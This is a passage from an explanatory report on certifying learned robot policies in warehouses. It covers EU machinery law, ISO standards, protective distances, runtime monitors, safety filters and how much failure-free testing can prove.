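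Point 1.2.1 also requires that self-evolving machines not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and that it be possible at all times to correct them to keep them safe. For the warehouse robots, the movement space could be a set of aisles. But Mahler observes that users often decide a robot's tasks and working area, and change them frequently, so a manufacturer may find it difficult to define these limits in advance.

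The third point, 1.3.7, concerns moving parts and applies whether or not a machine learns. Manufacturers must prevent dangerous contact and "the psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machinery". Their measures must suit both direct interaction and mere coexistence in a shared space. This duty also protects the pickers because, unlike the duty to communicate planned actions, it is not restricted to operators. A robot could fail the requirement by repeatedly startling people, even if it never touched them. The Regulation does not define how to measure stress or what level is too much.

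If the narrower reading of "self-evolving" is correct, a robot with frozen policies could probably avoid both the need for a notified body and the duties to communicate planned actions and record safety decisions, which use the same term. It would still have to meet the rules on stress and the separate rules for autonomous mobile machines. Mahler explains that these machines must either stay in a specified zone or detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. They also need a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or start them, or move them to a safe state. The Regulation does not specify how many people must supervise a fleet or how closely they must watch it.

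### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, was originally going to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. It treats an AI system as "high-risk" if the system is a product or a product's safety component, and also needs third-party assessment. Manufacturers would have had to satisfy both laws for such a system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so only a few of the Act's provisions still apply directly, including the test for which systems are high-risk. The detailed requirements will go into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. According to *Digital Omnibus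 on AI*, a summary by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, this amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

Those requirements still depend on a *delegated act*, a measure that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. It has to reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management and the quality of training data;
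- technical documentation, record-keeping and information for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- the manufacturer's quality management and its keeping of logs;
- monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation starts to apply more than eighteen months earlier, so a manufacturer could sell a learned safety component in the meantime without meeting specific legal requirements for its training data. The general duties would still apply, including risk assessment and, where Annex I requires it, assessment by a notified body.

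The allocation policy will probably remain outside these rules even after 2028. Under the Omnibus, an AI system intended solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" does not fulfil a safety function. Its definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure or malfunction endangers people, but a policy that crowds an aisle to fill orders faster may be working as intended. Even a policy that met this definition would be high-risk under these product rules only if it needed third-party assessment. Separate rules on algorithmic management may apply to how it assigns work to people.

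Wolny and colleagues also point out that a frozen person detector might be high-risk only because no harmonised standard covers it. Once a suitable standard appears, the detector's maker could certify it without a notified body. The detector would then leave the high-risk category and face fewer legal requirements, even though its behaviour had not changed.

### Robot standards and their gaps

Existing standards cover only part of the new law. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, describes a review of around 670 machinery standards. The Commission planned to restrict their legal effect where they did not meet new requirements, such as those on AI safety. A manufacturer could fully follow such a standard and still have to show separately that its learned safety component was acceptable.

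ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robot arms. Part 1 applies to the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 applies to the integrator who builds it into a working application. This division makes sense because the same arm is far more dangerous holding a blade than a cardboard box. The new edition is more explicit about safety functions, and Part 2 now includes the earlier guidance on how hard an arm may press or strike a person in a collaborative task.

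ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including most robots that carry goods around warehouses. It requires them to detect people in their path and specifies simple objects for testing this. One is an upright cylinder 70 millimetres across, about the width of a leg, and another is a cylinder 200 millimetres across that lies on the floor like a body. These objects are better suited to testing a laser scanner, which measures the distance to anything solid, than a neural network trained to recognise people in camera images. The network might miss a plain cylinder but detect real people, or its developers might train it on cylinders without making it any better at detecting a crouching warehouse worker.

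ISO 3691-4 also excludes areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards. The pickers can be trained, but a warehouse that lets untrained visitors into the aisles cannot rely on the standard alone.

The American ANSI/A3 R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, including vehicles that carry an arm, which fall between the two ISO standards. Part 1 is for manufacturers, Part 2 is for integrators, and the series reserves a third part for users. This division matches how responsibility is split in practice, and integrators in particular need it because a mobile arm can reach people whom a stationary one could not.

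Balancing robots need different rules. Most machines are safest when a stop circuit cuts their power, but a two-legged robot may then fall on someone. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels, and it has to define a safe stop for machines that need power to stay upright. If a learned policy controls the balance, that policy must keep working during the stop, which makes it part of the safety function. The maker then cannot rely only on a simple scanner and brake for protection.

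Even the basic rules for separating people from machines are unsettled. At the April meeting, France objected that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general design standard, would allow alternatives to physical guards where guards are impractical. France considered this incompatible with the Machinery Regulation. Robots and pickers have to share the aisles in the example warehouse, so the outcome of this dispute could affect which protective measures its integrator can use.

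The published standards provide no test for whether a learned steering policy is safe enough, and no limit on how many close passes an allocation policy may create. A safety case could fill these gaps, but Wolny and colleagues report that safety cases are rare in machinery manufacturing, and they found no detailed example for AI in a machine. They also criticise the law, because neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act gives a reason why meeting its requirements would be enough to make a system safe. A notified body therefore has to decide whether a system is safe without an agreed argument to check.

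### What a performance level measures

Machinery standards give precise figures for the reliability of safety functions. ISO 13849-1 rates the parts of a control system that carry out a safety function by *performance level* (PL), from a to e. Each level covers a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it can keep the function from working when needed, for example when a relay sticks and no longer cuts power to a motor.

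The last column applies each band to the 240,000 robot-hours that the example fleet accumulates in a year, assuming one stop circuit per robot.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 2.4 to 24 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 0.72 to 2.4 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 0.024 to 0.24 |
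| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 0.0024 to 0.024 |

The designer chooses the required level from the severity of the possible injury, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. For some machines, a standard sets the level. ISO 3691-4, for example, requires level d for detecting people. At that level, the example fleet would have at most one dangerous failure about every four years. Most of these failures would not injure anybody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the robot's way before the fault is repaired.

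Engineers calculate the figure from how often the components fail, how the circuit is arranged, and how many faults its self-checks catch. Duplicating components helps because they usually wear out at different times. If two relays each stick once in 1,000 demands, independently of each other, both will stick on the same demand once in a million.

A neural network's errors do not follow this pattern. If a network fails to recognise a crouching picker, the fault has been there since training, and installing a second copy would not help because it would have the same fault. ISO 13849-1 handles mistakes in conventional software through rules for specifying, writing and testing it, and does not assign it a failure rate. Those rules depend on written requirements of a kind that a learned policy lacks.

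Even a reliable stop circuit acts only when something triggers it. If the steering policy is the only part that looks for people and it fails to detect the picker, a working level e circuit will not stop the robot from hitting her. A separate scanner can trigger the circuit without the policy's help, but its performance level covers faults in the device and does not guarantee that its beam will reach a person behind a trolley.

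A performance level does not suit the policy, because its hourly rate of missed detections depends on how often a site sends robots past people. Three missed detections in 240,000 robot-hours is 0.0000125 an hour, which falls within level a. Under the allocation policy that creates 200 close passes an hour, the same network would miss twelve people a year, or 0.00005 an hour, with no change to its weights. The stop circuit's rating depends on its hardware, so it still applies when the robot moves to another site.

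## Design and proof of limits the policy cannot override

The main way to certify a machine whose policy nobody understands is to make its safety independent of that policy. Designers put a simple component between the policy and the motors that slows or stops the robot whenever a measured quantity, such as the distance to the nearest person, reaches a limit. An assessor can then check that component, its sensors and the brakes while assuming that the policy might command anything. In the example warehouse, the scanner and brake do this job.

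Training a policy to behave safely is a poor substitute for limits it cannot override. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that real-world data rarely contain catastrophic failures, so a policy is trained least on the situations where mistakes do the most harm.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this independence by the share of hazards judged intolerable in the risk assessment that have a barrier that acts without relying on the learned policy. Such barriers include safety-rated stops, mechanical limits, and separately enforced caps on speed or force.

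Suppose a warehouse robot poses five hazards. It could drive into a standing picker, drive into someone crouching behind a trolley, crush someone against the racking, shed its load in a fast turn, or turn back towards a picker who has just stepped out behind it. The scanner and brake are meant to prevent the first three, and a speed cap in turns prevents the fourth. If only the policy prevents the fifth, then limits the policy cannot override cover four of the five hazards, or 80%.

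Yang and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a measure of the remaining risk or as a pass mark. A barrier's dependability is limited by its timing, its communication channel and the area its sensors cover. The crouching picker counts as protected here even if the scanner's beam never reaches her, and the one unprotected hazard could cause more injuries than the other four together. The measure is more useful for deciding what to test again after an update. If the steering weights change, the fifth hazard must be tested again, but the evidence for the other four remains valid until somebody changes the barriers or the operating domain.

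### How early the robot must start to stop

A technical specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, describes a method called speed and separation monitoring for robots that must not touch people while moving. The robot must keep at least a protective distance S from the nearest person:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

In this formula, v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time before the brakes act, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets closer to the robot than the part of the body the sensor has detected. Z is the possible error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

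The table applies the formula to a warehouse robot that travels at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so braking takes half a second.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) | 0.960 |
| The robot travels before the brakes act | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.150 |
| The robot brakes | 1.5² ÷ (2 × 3) | 0.375 |
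| Intrusion allowance | | 0.200 |
| Measurement error | | 0.100 |
| Protective distance | | 1.785 |

The protective distance is about 1.79 metres, and the person's own walking accounts for more than half of it. Halving the robot's speed reduces the distance to 1.03 metres, because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. Replacing the laser scanner with a camera network that took 0.2 seconds longer to react would add 0.62 metres.

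Assuming that people move more slowly can make the same robot look much safer. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres a second for people near a robot arm, citing the size of the workspace. That may be reasonable at a bench, but in the warehouse it would cut the protective distance to 1.31 metres, which is too short for a picker walking at a normal pace. A picker jogging at 2.5 metres a second needs about 2.3 metres.

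The machine's own performance also changes as it ages. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a robot starts with a protective distance of 1.90 metres. Then its braking weakens from 2.0 to 1.2 metres per second squared, its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds and its position error grows by 10 centimetres. The distance it needs rises to 2.86 metres, mostly because of the weaker braking. A person 2 metres away is still safe according to the original calculation, but is now 0.86 metres too close. An operator who measures stopping distance only when the robots arrive would miss this change.

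### Arms and mobile robots

Standards writers developed the formula for robot arms. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that Part 1 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 excludes applications involving mobile platforms. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) finds no standard that is both specific to mobile robot systems and applicable to a range of deployments.

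An engineer can still use the formula for a mobile robot, but the inputs are harder to determine. An arm is bolted to one spot, and its surroundings can stay much the same for years. A warehouse robot carries its scanner as it moves, passes blind corners, and brakes differently when it is loaded or on a dusty floor. It can also come up behind a person who is standing still.

In an aisle 2.5 metres wide, a robot also cannot pass a picker while staying 1.79 metres away. The designer could instead guard only the distance the robot needs to stop. That distance is 0.525 metres from full speed, so a protective field of about 0.63 metres would cover it and the measurement error. This would protect a picker who stands still, but not one who steps towards the robot.

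It is better for the robot to slow down as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an arm with a warning field around a smaller protective field. The arm works at full speed when the warning field is clear, slows steadily as a person moves through it, and stops when they reach the protective field. If the warning field began at 3 metres and the protective field at 1.79 metres, the arm would run at about half speed when the person was 2.4 metres away. For a mobile robot, the protective field should also shrink as the robot slows. The robot could then pass a picker at 0.75 metres a second with little more than a metre between them.

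### A monitor with a machine-checked proof

A runtime monitor compares these distances and triggers a stop. Its software can be short enough to prove correct. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for human-robot collaboration written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so the program that runs is the same one that the proofs describe.

The user sets a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum contact force. The monitor receives the current distance, speed and force, whether a person is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. It rates the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency, and then lets the robot continue, slows it, or orders a protective or emergency stop. Rashid proved that:

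- the monitor never chooses an action that its rules forbid for that rating;
- the robot continues unrestricted only when the rating is safe;
- the monitor always chooses the mildest action that the rules allow.

Rashid ran the monitor on seven test situations. Two led to normal operation, two to slowing, two to a protective stop and one to an emergency stop, as the proofs required. The tests used no physical robot or live sensor.

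These proofs rule out some mistakes, such as a case the programmer forgot. But they hold for every choice of thresholds, so a stopping distance of one centimetre would satisfy them as well as 1.79 metres does. Rashid leaves that choice to whoever installs the system. The proofs also don't check whether the inputs are accurate. In one of the seven test situations nobody is present, and the monitor correctly lets the robot continue. If the scanner misses a picker, the monitor receives the same input and lets the robot continue, so the robot can hit her without contradicting the proofs.

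This limit applies to formal methods generally. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, concludes that formal checks can give strong guarantees only when the criteria, the measurements of the robot's surroundings and the assumptions about motion fit the task. For a monitor with four thresholds, the decision logic was probably the easiest part to get right.

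### Safety filters and the barrier condition

A safety filter lets the robot keep working closer to the limit, because it changes the policy's command only as much as it must. Engineers first define a quantity h that is positive or zero when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot approaching a stack of pallets, h could be the distance to the pallets minus half a metre of clearance. At each step the filter picks the command closest to the policy's own, among those that satisfy the *control barrier condition*:

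rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

The constant a sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining distance. Suppose it is 1 per second. When h is 2 metres, the robot may close the gap at up to 2 metres a second, so a command of 1.5 metres a second goes through unchanged. When h is 0.8 metres, the limit is 0.8 metres a second. The permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary, so the robot never crosses it, whatever the policy commands.

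This works only if some available command meets the condition at every step. Suppose h is 0.8 metres and the obstacle ahead is a picker walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, rather than a stack of pallets. The robot must now reverse at 0.8 metres a second or more. If another robot is behind it, no safe command exists and the guarantee no longer holds. Robots also cannot change speed instantly, so the designer has to build the braking limits into h.

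Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, tested barrier functions on real mobile robots among pedestrians. They used three types of robot, up to three at a time, at top speeds of 0.5 to 1.5 metres a second, and ran each setting ten times. No robot hit anyone. In the fastest runs with pedestrians, the minimum distances were between 0.83 and 1.14 metres, above the required 0.7. In a longer pick-and-place trial with four robots and two pedestrians, the minimum was 0.71 metres, and the robots travelled about 9% further than with no pedestrians.

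These results are promising for efficiency, but they support a weaker safety claim than the mathematics suggests. The barrier functions were neural networks trained on about ten minutes of driving per robot type and half an hour of two people walking, so the filter was itself opaque. A motion-capture system supplied everyone's position, so the trials did not test whether a robot can detect a person. In the fastest runs, the robots averaged 1.32 to 1.38 metres a second. With the braking figures used above, a robot heading towards a pedestrian at that speed would need about 1.6 metres of separation, so the filter probably allowed approaches that speed and separation monitoring would forbid.

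Changing a policy's commands can also make the policy perform badly. When a filter pushes a robot off its intended path, the robot may reach a position that never occurred in training. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) avoid this by letting their filter only slow or stop a robot arm along its planned path. Before each movement, the filter computes every position that a person could reach while the arm is stopping. If a forbidden contact is possible, the arm brakes.

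Römer and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth. They ran each combination of task and policy 30 times, using a printed face for the measured fork trials. Without the filter, the arm spent an average of 56% of the time in states where forbidden contact was possible. With the filter, it never entered such a state, and it completed its task in 80% of runs, compared with 79% without the filter. On the sorting task, the arm completed 43% of runs with a conventional barrier filter and 80% with the new method.

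The guarantee in that study comes from the calculation, which assumes limits on measurement error and on how fast people move. The 30 runs mainly show that the arm remains useful under such a strict filter. Two of the tasks allowed gentle contact, which would be hard to copy in a warehouse. The energy limit for a hand that the gripper might trap was 0.014 joules, while a 200-kilogram robot moving at just 0.1 metres a second has 1 joule of kinetic energy. A blunt bumper would justify a higher limit than a gripper does, but heavy robots will mostly have to rely on keeping their distance from people.

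A filter that checks only the next action can also lead a robot into a position with no safe way to continue. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) describes a method that draws eight possible actions from a policy, discards those that fail a safety check, and executes the most promising of the rest. In simulated trials with a moving obstacle, the robot completed its task without a violation 89% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary filter and 34% for the policy alone. But in one decision the paper illustrates, four of the eight actions led to positions from which the policy would rarely produce another safe action. Moroncelli and Roveda therefore added a version that also estimates whether safe actions will remain available.

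### Conformal margins and what their probability means

Assuming that anyone might walk straight at the robot can make it stop for people who were never going to step into its path. The alternative is to forecast where each person will go and add a margin for error. *Conformal prediction* sets that margin from past errors and works with any forecasting method.

The procedure in Moroncelli and Roveda is roughly as follows. Engineers record a set of encounters, say 199 occasions when a picker walks near a robot. They run the forecasting software on each one and note its largest error, after scaling the errors to allow for less accuracy in forecasts further ahead. For a miss rate of at most 5%, they take the 190th smallest of these values, because 190 is 95% of 200, the number of encounters plus one. If that value corresponds to 0.4 metres at a given moment, the robot assumes the person could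 be anywhere within 0.4 metres of the position forecast for that moment.

The 5% is the probability that a new encounter includes at least one error larger than the margin. It is an average over encounters and over the sets of 199 encounters that the engineers could have recorded. It is not the probability of an injury, because it also counts errors made when a picker unexpectedly walks away from the robot. It may not hold for each person either. The forecasts could be accurate for 24 pickers and wrong every time for the twenty-fifth, who walks backwards while pulling a trolley, and the overall rate would still be 4%.

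In the warehouse, a 5% miss rate over 300,000 close passes a year would mean 15,000 misses. An operator who wanted a miss rate of one in 100,000 would have to record at least 100,000 encounters, which would take four months. The margin would then equal the largest error recorded, so one picker who broke into a run could determine the margin for the entire fleet.

Conformal prediction also requires the recorded encounters and the later ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. Moroncelli and Roveda also assume that the moving hazard does not react to the robot, but pickers do react. If the operator records encounters in the first week, when pickers give the robots plenty of room, the margin will suit cautious people. Six months later, the pickers may have learned that robots always stop, and may step out in front of them without looking. The 5% would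 then no longer hold, and the operator could not tell this from the original calculation.

Recording new encounters helps, but a new margin changes how the robots behave, and the pickers may adapt again. A wider margin makes robots stop earlier, which could encourage people to cut in front of them. The operator should keep comparing current forecast errors with the recorded ones, and return to a fixed worst-case speed if the two diverge.

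Engineers can also use conformal methods to test a filter as a whole. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, describes a test that samples many starting situations, simulates each one and counts the failures. The result is a bound on the failure rate with a confidence level, such as 95% confidence that at most 1% of starting situations lead to a violation. The bound applies to situations drawn in the same way as the test's, over the same length of simulated time. If the simulated pickers never crouch, the bound does not cover pickers who do.

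### Undetected people and mistaken identity

Nearly everything above fails if the sensors miss a person. A second sensor of a different type helps when lighting or dark clothing interferes with the first, but neither can detect a person behind a loaded trolley.

A limit that does not depend on detection can still protect someone out of sight. Suppose racking at a corner hides people until they are 1.2 metres from the robot. With the braking figures above, the robot can stop in time only if it is moving at about 0.9 metres a second or less. A speed cap stored on the map, and enforced outside the policy, can slow the robot to that speed at the corner whether or not anyone is there. This makes trips slower even when the corner is empty. The cap also fails if somebody leaves a pallet in the aisle and creates a blind spot that is not on the map.

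Some filters reduce their caution by inferring what kind of person is nearby, which adds another source of error. In Hu's simulated example, a driverless vehicle meets someone who could be a pedestrian moving at up to 2 metres a second or a Segway rider moving at up to 8. Once the vehicle puts the probability of a rider below 20%, it stops guarding against the higher speed. Hu also describes a simulated opponent that learned to move in ways that kept the vehicle unsure. A picker is unlikely to do that on purpose, but a filter could easily mistake someone on a powered pallet truck for someone on foot. Hu's remedy is to use the less cautious filter only where the identification is likely to be reliable. This seems sensible but has so far been tried only in simulation.

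### When stopping causes harm

A two-legged robot may fall if a stop cuts its power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a safety chain engineers can still certify for such a robot. The researchers put a small humanoid in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. If a person broke the beams, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stay balanced.

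Established methods work for most of this chain. In a Siemens reference design, the parts that detect a problem and decide to stop have a combined rate of about six dangerous failures per billion hours. That design then cuts the power. The humanoid instead relies on its own balancing policy for this last step. The policy runs on a computer that is not safety-rated, and nobody can assign the step a failure rate or a performance level. The robot may also receive the stop command while only one foot is on the ground.

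Ding and colleagues do not claim to have certified the complete system. The light curtain works independently of the policy, but the stop depends on it, so counting the two together as a barrier in Yang and colleagues' measure would be misleading. Until someone solves this problem, the safest arrangement is to keep people out of reach of a falling robot.

Frequent stops may also tempt staff to defeat the protection. In the humanoid cell, a person must clear the cause of each stop and then confirm a restart. If the warehouse robots had the same rule and every close pass stopped a robot, there would be 50 restarts an hour. At a minute each, they would occupy one worker for most of the shift. A supervisor with late orders might shrink the protective fields or switch off a scanner, and the certificate would then describe protection that was no longer in place.

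None of the trials above ran long enough, or under enough commercial pressure, to measure how often this happens, but the design should still account for it. Robots can restart automatically after an ordinary protective stop if the area is clear and the risk assessment permits it. The operator can lock the scanner settings, log every change to them, and find out where stops occur. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes tracking where people stand around a robot and using that record to redesign the speeds and fields. This could remove many unnecessary stops, but a field based on past positions may be too small where people have only recently started working.

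### Limits on the allocation policy

Allocation needs barriers too, because no scanner can stop a policy from sending too many robots into one aisle. A few lines of conventional code between the allocation policy and the fleet can reject any assignment that breaks a limit. In the example warehouse, the code could cap the number of robots in an aisle, forbid a new job that makes a robot turn round within five metres of a person, and limit each picker's total lifting.

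These rules, like a filter that checks one action at a time, can permit a series of actions that leaves no acceptable option. Every morning assignment may be acceptable, yet by three o'clock all 25 pickers could be close to their lifting limits with a lorry-load of heavy orders left. The code would then have to block the work, and the manager would want to override it. To avoid this, the software should reserve lifting capacity for the rest of the shift, or the site should have an agreement in place that late orders will wait.

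Setting the limits is harder than proving and enforcing them. Engineers can calculate a protective distance from measured speeds and braking performance, but no similar formula gives a safe pace of work, and the harm from pace builds up over weeks. A cap of 100 picks an hour is as easy to prove and enforce as a cap of 200, and only evidence about the pickers' health could show whether either is low enough.

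## How much testing can show before deployment

Barriers such as the scanner and the speed cap can fail, and they leave some hazards entirely to the learned policy. Before pickers have to rely on the system, the manufacturer can test it and count its failures. A system good enough to sell will rarely fail during a test, so the value of testing depends largely on how much a test without failures proves.

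### The failure-free rule

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per robot-hour. The probability of running for T robot-hours without one is e^(−λT). To rule out a particular rate, a tester chooses T so that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/λ

If no failure occurs during the test, the tester can rule out a failure rate of λ or higher with 95% confidence. This means that a system with failure rate λ would fail at least once in 95 out of 100 such tests, not that the tested system is 95% likely to be safe.

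In the example warehouse, a robot driving into a person counts as a dangerous failure. To show that this happens less than once per million robot-hours, or about once every four years at this site, the operator needs 3 million robot-hours without such a collision. The fleet accumulates 240,000 robot-hours a year, so the test takes 12.5 years.

A plan that allows one collision takes longer. The probability of at most one failure is e^(−λT) × (1 + λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 4.74. That is 4.74 million robot-hours, or about 20 years. The operator has to choose between these plans in advance. An operator who plans to test for 12.5 years but extends the test to 20 if there is a collision has a 7.6% chance of approving a system that fails once per million hours, instead of 5%.

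Good systems can fail such a test too. The claim in the warehouse's safety case is that the steering policy misses at most one person in 100,000 close passes. A year produces 300,000 close passes, so one year without a miss would support the claim. But a policy must be much better than claimed to be likely to pass. One with half the claimed miss rate has only a 22% chance of getting through the year without a miss, and one with a tenth of the claimed rate has a 74% chance.

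The safety case sets a limit of 0.01 serious collision injuries a year, which would take 300 years to confirm directly. It therefore splits the injury rate into the rate of missed detections, how often the scanner catches them, and the share of misses that injure someone. Each part is easier to test, but the result depends on the assumptions that connect them. Ten similar warehouses could also pool their test data, provided they all ran the same version of the software.

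### The classic results

Testing would take much longer for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be 10 billion hours. A failure would take 1.14 million years to appear, on average, when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. They assumed a constant probability of failure per input, and noted that testing would take even longer if the probability varied.

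Engineers can also try to predict a program's reliability by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the reliability target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

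Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. The allocation policy might qualify, since it decides only every ten seconds. If a simulator could run each round in a tenth of a second, it could simulate 12.5 years of decisions in about a month. But someone also has to judge whether each decision was acceptable, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the program. A round of job assignments can look harmless and still contribute to an overcrowded aisle ten minutes later.

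*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines what a failure-free test implies about future reliability. It assumes a constant failure rate, tests that represent real use, and an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. After any period without failure, this observer should give the system a 50% chance of lasting that long again. A year without failure in a warehouse would therefore imply a 50% chance of another, but only a 9% chance of ten further years without failure.

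Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing but recognises the same difficulty.

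Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the failure-free rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and about 96 people would die during the test. For injuries and ordinary crashes, which are far more common, a few million failure-free miles would be enough.

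These figures assume that neither the cars nor their surroundings change, and that mileage is the only evidence. They also depend on the size of the fleet. In a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins. Jones's arithmetic is right, but a company that needs 100,000 cars on the road for its evidence exposes the public to the risk before it has shown that the cars are safe.

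### Starting from a prior claim

The failure-free rule leaves out what engineers knew before the test, such as a proof that the monitor's logic is correct. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) takes this knowledge into account. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation begins with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior. In the version of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) that Zhao and colleagues use, they mainly need to supply the probability θ that the system already meets an engineering goal ε, a failure rate lower than the limit p that the test is meant to establish. Many priors are consistent with that probability. *Conservative Software Reliability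 Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the method updates all of them and takes the worst result.

For a failure-free test, the worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt just above the limit, where a test is least likely to expose a bad system. After T robot-hours without a failure, confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least:

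θe^(−εT) ÷ [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

Suppose the warehouse's limit is one collision per million robot-hours, the engineering goal is one per 100 million, and the assessor is 90% confident that the system meets the goal. The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The test only has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes about 755,000 robot-hours without a collision. The table gives the collision-free hours needed for other starting odds.

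| Prior confidence in the goal | Robot-hours needed | Years at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 21.6 |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 12.4 |
| 80% | 1.6 million | 6.6 |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 3.1 |

Zhao and colleagues find a similar pattern for cars. Showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes 69 million failure-free miles if the assessor starts out 90% confident that it is, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident. The ordinary rule requires 275 million. An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test, because that is already the level of confidence the test is meant to establish.

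A collision during the test adds more to the required testing under this method than under the ordinary rule. If the assessor has 90% prior confidence and allows that the true rate could be as low as one collision in 10 billion robot-hours, a single collision raises the required testing from 3.1 years to about 41, twice as long as under the ordinary rule. A system that good would almost never have a collision, so the collision is strong evidence against the prior claim.

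The 90% therefore needs a reliable source other than the test itself, because using the test would count the same evidence twice. A developer's track record is not much help. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, someone who began with no opinion should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But a project counts as a success only if its system met the engineering goal, and confirming a rate of one collision per 100 million robot-hours would take 1,250 years at a site like this one.

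A better source is a simple safety mechanism that does not use machine learning, such as the warehouse's scanner and brake. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar mechanisms, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Even this can justify 90% only for failures the mechanism can prevent.

Poor records can also undermine the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even cautious use of records could lead to dangerously optimistic claims when the records count a safety monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. In the warehouse, stopping for an empty aisle wastes a few seconds, but failing to stop for a picker could break her leg, so the test log has to separate these errors from the beginning.

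### Getting more from each test

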